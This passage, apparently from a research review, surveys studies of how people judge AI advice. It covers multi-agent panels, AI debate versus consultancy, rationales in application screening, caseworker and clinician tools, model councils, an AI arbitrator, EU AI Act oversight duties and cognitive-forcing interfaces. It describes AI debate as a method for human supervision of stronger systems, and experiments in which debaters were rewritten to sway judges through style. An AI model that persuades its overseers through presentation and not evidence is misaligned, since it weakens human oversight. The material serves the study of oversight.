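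Participants preferred the discussion among agents to the single AI, and liked taking part themselves best. Having an agent speak for them closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness between the single AI and direct participation, and 68% of the gap in satisfaction. But each process produced its own budget, so people may have been judging the budget rather than the process. They may also have valued having a representative, which is a form of voice, more than the discussion. A benefits applicant has no such representative when all the agents in the transcript represent the office.

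## Experiments with people judging AI debates

In a debate, each AI argues for a different answer and attacks the other's case. If the benefits office held a debate about the refused claim, one agent would defend the refusal and another would argue for the applicant. In the panel's transcript, an agent mentioned the March payment and then endorsed the refusal anyway, which the applicant's agent in a debate could not do. A debate therefore always includes objections, whereas a panel may present none, and people rarely resist a unanimous panel.

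### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers over several rounds, and a judge picks the winner. Developers could then train the AIs on the judges' verdicts. The researchers assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so honest arguments should tend to win.

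Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They have the consultant argue for the right answer in half the sessions and the wrong one in the rest. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges make more mistakes with a consultant than with a debate. When the consultants were human, many of these mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate could point out.

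Consultancy is an unusually weak baseline for debate because no office would keep a system that was wrong half the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add in *Confirmation bias* that consultancy does not show how people judge arguments when they know which answer a mostly reliable system prefers. Reviewers are usually in that position.

### Judges with strong prior beliefs

In 2024, Akbir Khan and co-authors had people judge AI debates about texts that only the debaters could read, and the judges reached up to 88% accuracy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, on which many people already have firm opinions. They recruited 34 people whose views were in line with the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics. The judges decided whether claims were true, such as one comparing homemade cloth masks with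 surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles.

Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. Across 448 debates and 448 consultancies, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancies. Mainstream judges were right 71.1% of the time after a debate and 55.9% after a consultancy. Sceptics were right 69.0% of the time after a debate and 64.3% after a consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

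Mainstream judges did worst when a consultant argued against their initial belief, with their accuracy falling from 65.5% to 52.6%. They switched to the consultant's answer in 77 of these 116 sessions, correcting 31 mistakes and giving up 46 right answers, although Rahman and colleagues suggest that disagreement often made judges resist. Judges switched in 78% of the cases where the consultant was right and 61% of those where it was wrong. They gave in too easily to a one-sided case, as did the readers of deceptive explanations.

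Debate also helped judges tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than just making them more suspicious. Across all sessions, judges ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, a discrimination score (the difference between the two rates) of 0.21. After debates, they chose the right side 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%, a score of 0.40.

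Debate also made judges less likely to accept a right answer (70% instead of 84%). If judges reacted the same way to a consultant that was right in 80% of cases, like the system in the benefits office, they would be about 75% accurate with the consultant and 70% accurate with debates. They would be more accurate with the consultant than with debates once it was right more than about 70% of the time. But they would still accept 63% of the consultant's wrong answers, compared with 30% after debates. An office that cares most about preventing wrongful refusals might reasonably choose debates despite their lower accuracy.

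Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong became 20.0 points more confident with a consultant and 9.9 points more with a debate. In both conditions, judges who reported more than 80% confidence were the most overconfident.

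### Correcting mistakes and keeping right answers

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Its 507 participants each saw one debate or consultancy and chose between two statements. In one pair, about the United States in the 1970s, the true statement was that the country had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and consultants.

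The experiment had five conditions. In one, people read a debate and then answered a question about a related point, to test whether they had learned anything more general. In two others, they discussed the debate afterwards, either with a few other participants or with two AIs that each defended one of the statements.

| Condition | Accuracy at first | After the AI arguments | After discussion | Average confidence, first to last |
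|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – | 57 to 73 |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – | 58 to 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – | 53 to 57 |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% | 56 to 71 |
| Debate, then discussion with two AIs | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% | 63 to 76 |

The gain in the plain debate condition was the only statistically significant change in accuracy. People in that condition happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing and finished only moderately above it. Their final accuracy was 9 points higher than in the consultancy condition, but with 80 to 92 people per group, that gap could be due to chance. Of the three conditions without discussion, consultancy raised confidence the most, although it did not improve accuracy at all.

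Carro and colleagues emphasise that people corrected their judgments after debates. The next table, calculated from the results of both experiments, shows that people corrected mistakes about as often after hearing a single consultant.

| Judges and protocol | Right first answers abandoned | Wrong first answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream: consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| COVID-19, mainstream: debate | 13% | 43% |
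| COVID-19, sceptical: consultancy | 25% | 49% |
| COVID-19, sceptical: debate | 17% | 46% |
| Science and technology: consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Science and technology: debate | 11% | 35% |

Debate did better than consultancy because fewer judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which Rahman and colleagues call a harmful reversal. Among mainstream judges, harmful reversals occurred in 8.6% of all debate sessions and 22.9% of all consultancy sessions. In the science and technology experiment, 4 of the 38 people who started with the right answer abandoned it after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy.

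In a debate, a person who starts with the right answer always hears one side defend it, while with a consultant they have an even chance of hearing only the case against it. A debate might therefore help the benefits reviewer most by supporting a doubt they already have. A reviewer who had noticed the March deposit would see an agent argue the same point, and might be less inclined to drop it.

Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, but average confidence rose further, from 66 to 71. Discussion with two AIs raised confidence from 71 to 76, and accuracy rose slightly, though that gain could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of people who had judged the same debate without consulting one another. In groups of three, the majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident members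 raised the figure after the debate to 65.3%. An office that wants several people to review a difficult case may learn more from their separate votes than from a meeting.

### When people know the system's answer

Judges in these debates did not know which side, if either, the AI considered right. Reviewers normally see a decision first, and may then show confirmation bias (the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs) by giving more weight to arguments that support it.

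Recchia and colleagues tested arguments for both sides in a situation closer to the reviewer's. Their 192 participants answered four questions, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. After making a first guess, they could ask GPT-3.5 for its answer and question it freely. They knew that the model was right most of the time, and each person received three questions that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers.

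People who read both arguments ended up 73% accurate, and the others 69%. The difference was not statistically significant, and neither group outperformed the model, which was right 75% of the time. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. But they also made people move less towards the model's answer in general, with no clear sign that people distinguished better between its right and wrong answers. People's stated probabilities became slightly less accurate (a Brier score of 0.376, compared with 0.329), perhaps because they also became less sure of correct answers. As with the COVID-19 claims, extra doubt helps less when the adviser is usually right.

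Some people found contradictions without any staged opposition. Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases that the model had got wrong. In 40 of those 72, they got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation.

A display can also announce who won the debate. In *Beyond Detection*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2025) built a fact-checking system in which two teams of four AI agents argue over whether a claim is true, using evidence from Wikipedia. A panel of AI judges scores the teams, under rules that make a tie impossible, and the system presents its verdict with an account of the debate. It misjudged 99 of 448 recent claims. In an experiment with human readers, these accounts were about as persuasive as professional fact-checks when the verdict was right.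 When the verdict was wrong, they could reinforce people's misconceptions, even when readers also saw an accurate explanation written by a human.

Readers of such an account see the objections to the verdict being defeated. A failed objection may reassure people more than no objection, because the verdict appears to have survived a challenge. Han and colleagues did not isolate this effect, and people may have been persuaded mostly by the evidence in the accounts.

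The announced winner also depends on AI judges, and reading a debate does not reliably make them more accurate. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this change was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

### Arguments that win through style

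Debate favours the truth only if judges respond more to evidence than to how each side presents it. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether judges do this, using debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote some of one side's speeches to exploit common weaknesses in human judgment, changing features such as length, vocabulary and framing. The other side's speeches stayed the same, and neither side could invent facts.

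Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The changes shifted verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whichever side was right. People chose the side that spoke first 66.9% of the time when the researchers had altered that side, and 49.7% of the time when they had altered the other. The 8.6-point estimate is half of this gap.

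The evidence for an overall shift is fairly strong (p = .002), but the evidence for its details is weaker. The four types of change had estimated effects of between 7.1 and 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant on its own. Of the 72 people who judged an unaltered debate, 70.8% chose the first side, so the raw figures show a gain only when the researchers altered the second side. Liu and colleagues had also screened the debates with six AI judges, keeping an altered version only if it moved at least one judge towards the altered side and none away from it. The result therefore shows that style can sway people in debates selected because they swayed AI judges, and the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

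Perhaps more worrying, only about 51% of people who judged an unaltered debate named the culprit, little better than chance. The stories were difficult because, for the innocent suspect, the researchers had chosen the character readers most often suspected. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so the debates may still have helped, but hearing both sides often did not keep people from choosing a plausible wrong answer.

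People were also poor at noticing the manipulation. Among those who read an altered debate, 55% reported biased arguments, compared with 49% of those who read an unaltered one. Only 30% of those who read an altered debate could say which side had used biased arguments. The people who identified that side chose it less often than the others did (48% compared with 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit. Experience of judging debates did not help either.

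In the detective-story experiment, judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% overall. The tasks may explain the difference. A debate about supersonic flight can supply a decisive fact, such as the date the Concorde entered service, and people who recognise it have good reason to be confident. The detective stories contained misleading clues, so a person could feel sure because the clues fitted the wrong suspect. A reviewer cannot easily tell which kind of case they are judging, so confidence after a debate is not a safe reason to skip further checks.

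Liu and colleagues also report that judges were more accurate when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). This difference may largely reflect the stories rather than the speaking order, because that debater spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two, and some stories were much harder than others.

Judges' written explanations suggest that relying on physical evidence might help people judge correctly. Those who based their verdict mainly on such evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Much of this difference comes from one story about a stolen necklace, in which high-heel marks on a carpet pointed to the thief. In that story, judges who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the rest. Many of the rest suspected a colonel because his suit had large pockets,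 which showed only that he could have hidden the necklace. In an easier story, judges who cited physical evidence were slightly less accurate than the others.

### Choosing which objections to read

A debate cannot change the mind of someone who avoids reading the opposing arguments. *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking to see which arguments people read. Forty participants explored controversial questions, such as whether the United States should introduce a universal basic income, with two tools. One staged debates between characters played by GPT-4, and the other was a search tool that listed arguments for and against in two columns.

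With either tool, people split their reading time fairly evenly between the two sides. After an adjustment for how many characters took each side, arguments against their own view took up 52.4% of their reading time in the debates and 54.5% in the search tool, which showed the arguments in two lists. Neither this difference nor the difference in how far people's beliefs moved was statistically significant.

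Users of the debate tool could choose its characters, and on average they picked about one more supporter of their view than opponents. The adjusted reading times do not reflect this choice, and they exclude sessions in which people saw only one side. People who picked more opponents changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38), but they may have been more open to persuasion from the start.

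Participants with a stronger general tendency towards confirmation bias spent less time on opposing arguments in the search tool. The debates seemed to weaken this link, which Shi and colleagues call a buffering effect, but the evidence is weak (p = .085 for reading time and .150 for the number of times people's eyes rested on the text). Most of the questions have no agreed answer, so a change of belief would not show better judgment. The finding on participants' choice of characters may be more useful for reviewers. If an interface lets reviewers choose which objections to open, those most convinced by a decision may see the fewest reasons to question it.

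### When opposition improves judgment

An opponent helps most when it gives the judge relevant information the judge would otherwise lack. In the earlier research Carro and colleagues review, debate outperformed consultancy when the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. Without this advantage, debate did not consistently produce better answers than asking the judge without a debate. Another study they cite found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

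In the benefits office, an agent arguing for the applicant could point to the bank entry for March and note that other months show no similar deposits. The reviewer could check both within a minute. If the agent said only that the assessment might be unfair, and its opponent replied that the office had followed the standard rules, the reviewer would have no new way to decide between them and might side with whichever agent sounded more careful.

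Two agents can also argue fiercely and both miss the same issue. If neither accounts for a rule that exempts part of the applicant's income, they may spend every round on the March payment. A reviewer who sees them attack each other's arguments might assume they have covered everything worth disputing, and so see even less reason to look for the rule.

A good objection also doesn't help if the reviewer handles it badly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes the reliability of a human check using two error rates: how often the check would pass a false claim even when done properly, and how often people carry it out incorrectly. A debate can reduce the first by directing the reviewer to the right bank entry. The second depends on whether the reviewer opens that entry and reads the amount correctly.

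## Field studies and systems in use

Studies of people at work can show how much a display of deliberation raises agreement with an AI's advice, but seldom how much it raises over-reliance, because that requires knowing which advice is wrong. Laboratory researchers know because they inserted the errors themselves, but an organisation that uses AI to screen proposals or benefit claims usually does not.

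### Screening innovations with and without a rationale

In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether a written rationale makes people defer to an AI's recommendation. They worked with MIT Solve, which funds technology projects with a social purpose and whose staff reject about half of all applications before outside judges see the rest. The 228 participants screened 48 real applications to a 2024 challenge on health equity, making 3,002 decisions. Seventy-two were Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and 156 were students or recent graduates.

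An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), describes the procedure. Screeners passed or failed each application on five criteria. Three were factual, such as whether the project had at least a prototype. The other two required judgment: whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an outside reviewer's time. GPT-4 assessed every application on each criterion and wrote a rationale of about 200 words. Each screener worked, in random order, in two of three conditions: no recommendation, a recommendation alone, and a recommendation with its rationale. A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each application.

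The table gives the share of decisions that matched the AI's recommendation. In the first column, screeners had not seen it.

| AI's recommendation | No recommendation shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a matter of judgment | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| All recommendations | 54% | 73% | 75% |

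Most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself, and the rationale added only two points overall. But when the AI rejected an application on a matter of judgment, the rationale raised agreement by about 12 points (p = .006), with no clear difference between experts and others. It had no detectable effect when the AI rejected an application on factual grounds, which screeners could check in the application. The reported rates imply that the AI rejected only about 17 applications on matters of judgment, so a few unusually persuasive rationales could account for much of the effect.

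The AI was also much stricter than the screeners, passing 42% of the applications while unaided screeners passed 68%. Screeners who saw its recommendations passed 62%, and those who also saw rationales passed 57%. The AI was strict partly because the researchers counted a criterion as met only if GPT-4 gave it a score of at least 75%. They chose this threshold, which Lane and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary, because the organisers wanted to reject more than half of the applications. A screener who read 200 words about an application's weaknesses would not have known that the AI might have passed the application if the threshold had been slightly lower.

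To see whether rationales changed how carefully people worked, the researchers counted mouse clicks in three of the four sessions. When the AI rejected an application on factual grounds and gave a rationale, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it. When it rejected one on a matter of judgment and gave no rationale, screeners who clicked more rejected more applications. Lane and colleagues suggest that people without a rationale had to examine the application to find what was wrong with it, while people given one could rely on it. This is plausible, but the clicking results are correlational. Decision times did not differ between the conditions, and total clicks differed only marginally (p = .090). The evidence that people given rationales checked less is therefore weaker than the evidence that they agreed with the AI more.

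The later version attributes the agreement to how persuasive the rationales were and how consistent across criteria. Consistency is an unreliable sign of quality here, because the same model assessed all five criteria and could repeat one misreading in each.

The versions of the paper differ on whether the AI improved the screeners' choices. In the earlier one, people who saw only recommendations chose better applications, as rated by outside judges, than people in either of the other conditions. In the later one, both groups with AI help outperformed unaided screeners. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a newer version in which only bare recommendations improved decisions, and rationales led people to reject more applications that an expert panel would have advanced. In none of the three did rationales lead to better choices than recommendations alone.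 (Wright describes all 228 screeners as experienced evaluators, although most were students.)

Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the panel in the newer version had four experts, and that the rationales also reduced the number of weak applications that screeners let through. If so, the rationales mainly made people more willing to reject applications. That could suit an office that screens for fraud, but a fund looking for unusual ideas may lose more by rejecting a good one than by reading a few bad ones.

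### Caseworkers, moderators and clinicians

Few studies have observed officials who see a written rationale in their daily work. Most field research concerns scores and bare recommendations, and it shows that officials do not always defer to them. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether the government should intervene in a family. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range, which are easy to disregard because they do not clearly favour either decision. A written rationale might be harder to ignore in these cases, since a model can write a confident argument about a family whose score is average.

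An office's rules also affect how much weight a recommendation carries. Sweden's public employment service shows caseworkers an automated recommendation when they discuss a support programme with a jobseeker. According to *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, decisions about who may join the programme depend largely on the system's output. Where the rules leave caseworkers little discretion, an explanation can do little to change the decision, though it may change how they present the decision to the jobseeker.

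Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) reports that an AI assistant that fills in forms for caseworkers no longer shows all its processing details while it runs. The developers made this change because caseworkers complained that the details distracted them during conversations with clients, not because of evidence about errors. Caseworkers can still open the details. The tool also flags each field it has filled in and explains why it used particular data. These flags and explanations are probably more useful for catching mistakes than the processing details, because a caseworker can compare one field with one document or ask the client, who is often in the room.

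Content moderation is moving towards more explanation. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, describes a proposal to automate easy cases and have language models give human moderators reasons in hard ones, which involve ambiguous intent or cultural context. It presents this as a shift from pursuing accuracy alone to pursuing legitimacy. Moderators would then read the most reasons where the right answer is least clear, and rationales swayed the MIT Solve screeners most on similarly unclear applications. Moderators could check a reason that pointed to the relevant rule, but an argument for removing the post would mainly encourage them to agree.

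The evidence on clinicians comes mostly from experiments and simulations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of radiology cases, the output format made a large difference to how often physicians followed the model's wrong diagnoses. When the model's first choice was wrong, physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses followed it in 63% of cases if its explanation was correct and 80% if the explanation was also wrong, compared with 25% and 31% for the standard output. Physicians who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses 30% of the time, about as often as with the standard output. The list may have suggested that the model had considered the alternatives and ruled them out. However, the researchers used a different prompt for each format, so the wrong diagnoses were not necessarily the same, and some may have been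 more plausible than others.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows why the rate of agreement with wrong advice can overstate the advice's influence. When the AI displayed a wrong suggestion, physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 cases (57%). When it generated a wrong suggestion but did not display it, physicians still made the same mistake in 19 of 47 cases (40%). The display therefore accounts for at most part of the 57%, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = .09). A hospital that examined only its own records would lack this comparison.

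Asking clinicians how they use AI does not solve this problem. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee general practitioners in Germany, one trainee said, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it". Yet three participants recalled times an AI's answer nearly swayed them too much, and some named fluent, plausible wording as a source of bias. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported trusting wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones.

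### Model councils

Some commercial products now show users several models' answers to the same question. Researcher, the part of Microsoft's Copilot assistant that writes research reports, has an early-access feature called Model Council. It sends the user's question to a GPT model and a Claude model at the same time, keeps both full reports and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what each contributes. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a feature of the same name that also runs several models and shows where they agree and differ.

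Microsoft tells users that they can compare the reports and choose or combine them "with higher confidence". That description omits how often the models are right when they agree, and whether agreement should raise a user's confidence more on some questions than on others. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when models share mistakes, and two research agents can make the same mistake by finding the same web page. If a benefits adviser asked about an income limit and both agents relied on an outdated government notice, the summary would list the wrong figure as a point of agreement.

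In Model Council, the models work separately, so one model's answer cannot lead another to abandon a correct one, as can happen when agents confer. Their original reports remain available, so a user can check whether they cite the same source. The summary may discourage this check because it is meant to make comparison quick, but it also highlights where the models disagree, which helps when they make different mistakes.

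### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, which administers private alternatives to lawsuits, uses AI to prepare decisions in some two-party disputes. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the process covers construction and commercial cases that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, and both parties must agree to use it.

The parties first submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises these, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. It then produces an overview of the case, with each side's position, the main issues and a timeline. The parties can comment on this overview for the human arbitrator. The AI then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, and the arbitrator revises the draft as needed and issues the award. The parties don't see the analysis or the draft.

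The early stages give the parties real voice, because their corrections and comments reach the decision-maker before the decision. If the AI has left a late delivery out of the timeline, the contractor can point this out while it can still affect the award. These corrections also help with accuracy, since the parties know the facts of the dispute best. In the benefits office, a similar step would let the applicant explain the March payment before the system refused the claim.

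The parties have no say while the AI weighs their arguments. A party can object to an inaccurate summary of its position, but it can object to a poor reason for rejecting that position only if the reason appears in the final award. A losing party that confirmed the summary may also feel that it has less ground for complaint. But the award can be wrong even when the summary is accurate, so confirming the summary is no reason to accept the award.

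The arbitrator reviews an AI's analysis and a finished draft, which the arbitrator can accept or change. The association promises "100% human judgment" and says that an experienced arbitrator validates every AI output for logic, fairness and legal soundness. Whether that promise gives parties an accurate picture depends on how much arbitrators change the drafts. An arbitrator who nearly always signed the draft unchanged would still be issuing the award, but the parties would get less human judgment than the association had led them to expect.

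The association reports that cases finish 20% to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It does not report alongside these figures how satisfied the parties were, how often arbitrators changed the draft, or whether other arbitrators would have reached the same result, so the published results measure neither satisfaction nor correctness. Satisfaction would be hard to interpret on its own, since parties who pay less and wait less have good reason to be pleased with the service whatever they think of the award.

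### What builders and users want to see

Interview studies help explain why multi-agent systems display what they do. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology company who had built multi-agent tools and used them at work. The employees wanted transparency for several purposes, including debugging, auditing and winning users' trust. Some thought that developers needed complete logs of what each agent knew and did, but that a summary would serve ordinary users better. One thought that if agents talk in a group chat, users should see it as a group chat and be able to scroll through every message. Another wanted users to be told what the system could not do, which few products mention.

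One participant said that developers usually start to think about transparency "when things don't go as expected". A developer who opens a log after a failure knows there is an error and is looking for its cause, while a reviewer has to find out whether there is one. The same log can work well for the developer and badly for the reviewer, who has no sign of where to start in a long exchange where nothing looks unusual.

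The catch-22 in the title comes from another participant, who thought customers want proof that a system works before they care about transparency, even though transparency is crucial to their long-term trust. If this is typical, organisations will tend to add displays after they have come to depend on a system, when they have the most to lose from finding that it makes mistakes.

A companion article, *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters* (Naik, Toombs and colleagues, 2025), reports interviews with 13 Microsoft developers, apparently the same people. They described multi-agent systems as teams with specialised roles, such as assistant and reviewer, but also described errors that spread from one agent to the next and agents that got stuck in unproductive loops. An agent labelled "reviewer" may therefore be passing on another agent's mistake, even though the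 label suggests an independent check. Finding such mistakes is hard even for specialists. For *XAgen*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 practitioners and found that existing debugging tools did not match their needs.

Pareek, Govers, Kollerup and their co-authors compared five interfaces for multi-agent systems, each showing the agents' process differently. Participants used them to look up information and solve logic problems. The amount of detail they considered "just right" depended on the task, the interface, their own expertise and their general trust in AI. More detail took more effort to read and did not always give people the information they needed. This was a qualitative study of what people took as signs of transparency and trustworthiness, so it cannot show which interface led them to accept the fewest wrong answers.

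Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?*, asked 18 knowledge workers about a tool in which AI agents offer different perspectives on a problem. Participants stressed that they needed the tool to challenge them, and worried that such tools would reduce their contact with colleagues. Colleagues may know things about a case that are not in any document, and agents working from the same file cannot supply that knowledge.

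### Oversight and explanation in EU law

The EU's AI Act contains separate duties of oversight and explanation. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under Article 86, people significantly and adversely affected by a decision based on certain high-risk systems can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

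High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, screening job applicants, and helping courts or arbitrators apply the law to facts. The Act has been in force since August 2024, but the duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Article 86 is not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, which the postponed part of the Act defines, so it is unclear how far applicants can rely on it before that part applies.

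The two sets of duties can conflict. A benefits office might write a fluent explanation of each refusal to satisfy Article 86 and show the same text to its reviewers. If the text made reviewers less likely to question the refusal, it would worsen the automation bias that Article 14 addresses. Training reviewers to recognise this bias would help the office show that it had complied, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch.

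### When nobody knows the right answer

An organisation could show a rationale in randomly chosen cases and see whether reviewers agreed with the system more often, or applicants appealed less, in those cases. It would also need to know which decisions were right to tell whether those changes were for the better.

Appeal records are a poor measure of how often a system is wrong, because a persuasive display can discourage people from appealing wrong decisions. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 of 1,000 claims, and 30 of those 100 applicants appeal and win. The recorded error rate is 3%. If the office then adds transcripts that persuade 10 of the 30 not to appeal, the recorded rate falls to 2%. Complaints would probably fall too, although the office had still wrongly refused the same 100 people.

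Mistaken rejections can also be hard to detect. When MIT Solve turns down a project, nobody learns what it would have achieved with MIT Solve's support. Outside judges can rate the application instead, but they may share the screeners' preferences. Lane and colleagues warn that rationales may lead people to reject promising unconventional ideas. If the judges also undervalued those ideas, their ratings would make the rejections look correct.

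Re-examining randomly chosen cases, including ones nobody appealed, can uncover factual errors such as a miscounted income. It is less conclusive when the decision depends on judgment. If another arbitrator read the same construction dispute without the AI's draft and reached a different award, that would show that the two disagreed, but not which was wrong.

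## Interface designs meant to make reviewers question decisions

An office that finds its displays too persuasive could remove them or redesign the screen so that reviewers examine a decision before accepting it. A good redesign lowers acceptance of wrong decisions more than acceptance of right ones.

### Cognitive forcing

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and makes people think. Medicine already uses checklists and diagnostic time-outs this way. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. For each pictured meal, their 199 participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see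 it, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

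Forcing reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, people who used the forcing designs still did much worse than people who had no AI. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, apparently because forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on the meals where the AI was right (last row, calculated from the others). The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

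Participants rated the system as more complex with forcing (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64 without), but did not trust it significantly less. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing may mainly help people who enjoy mental effort. The evidence for this is mixed, because only those people improved significantly at getting both the ingredient and its replacement right, but people who enjoy mental effort less improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient.

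Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) later tested forcing on longer AI output in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

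The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was significant only against the what-if group, not against the group that answered no questions. A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, puts the assumptions group last for accuracy instead of first. It also reverses the order of the tasks, so one of the analyses may contain a coding mistake. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted the most faulty drafts, so an office that chose between these designs by asking its staff would probably pick the worse one.

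*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three lighter measures. Its 400 participants answered LSAT questions and estimated how many beans were in a jar, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was either unaltered or presented in one of three ways, with a warning to check it, with highlights on words for which the model's uncertainty was high, or in a form that implied the answer without stating it.

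The measures generally reduced over-reliance, but they also made people follow good advice less often. Only the warning improved the balance between rejecting bad advice and following good advice, and only on the LSAT questions. Implied answers helped people stick to their own good judgments in both tasks, but took significantly longer to read. The warning takes the least effort of the three, but each participant saw it on only four questions. A benefits reviewer who saw the same warning on every refusal might soon stop reading it.

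### Answering first

People who decide before seeing the AI's advice have their own answer to compare it with. In the hiring experiment by Chen and colleagues, everyone decided alone first, and visible reasoning still raised agreement with the AI. Deciding first therefore did not remove the effect, but the experiment cannot show how much it helped because no participants skipped that step.

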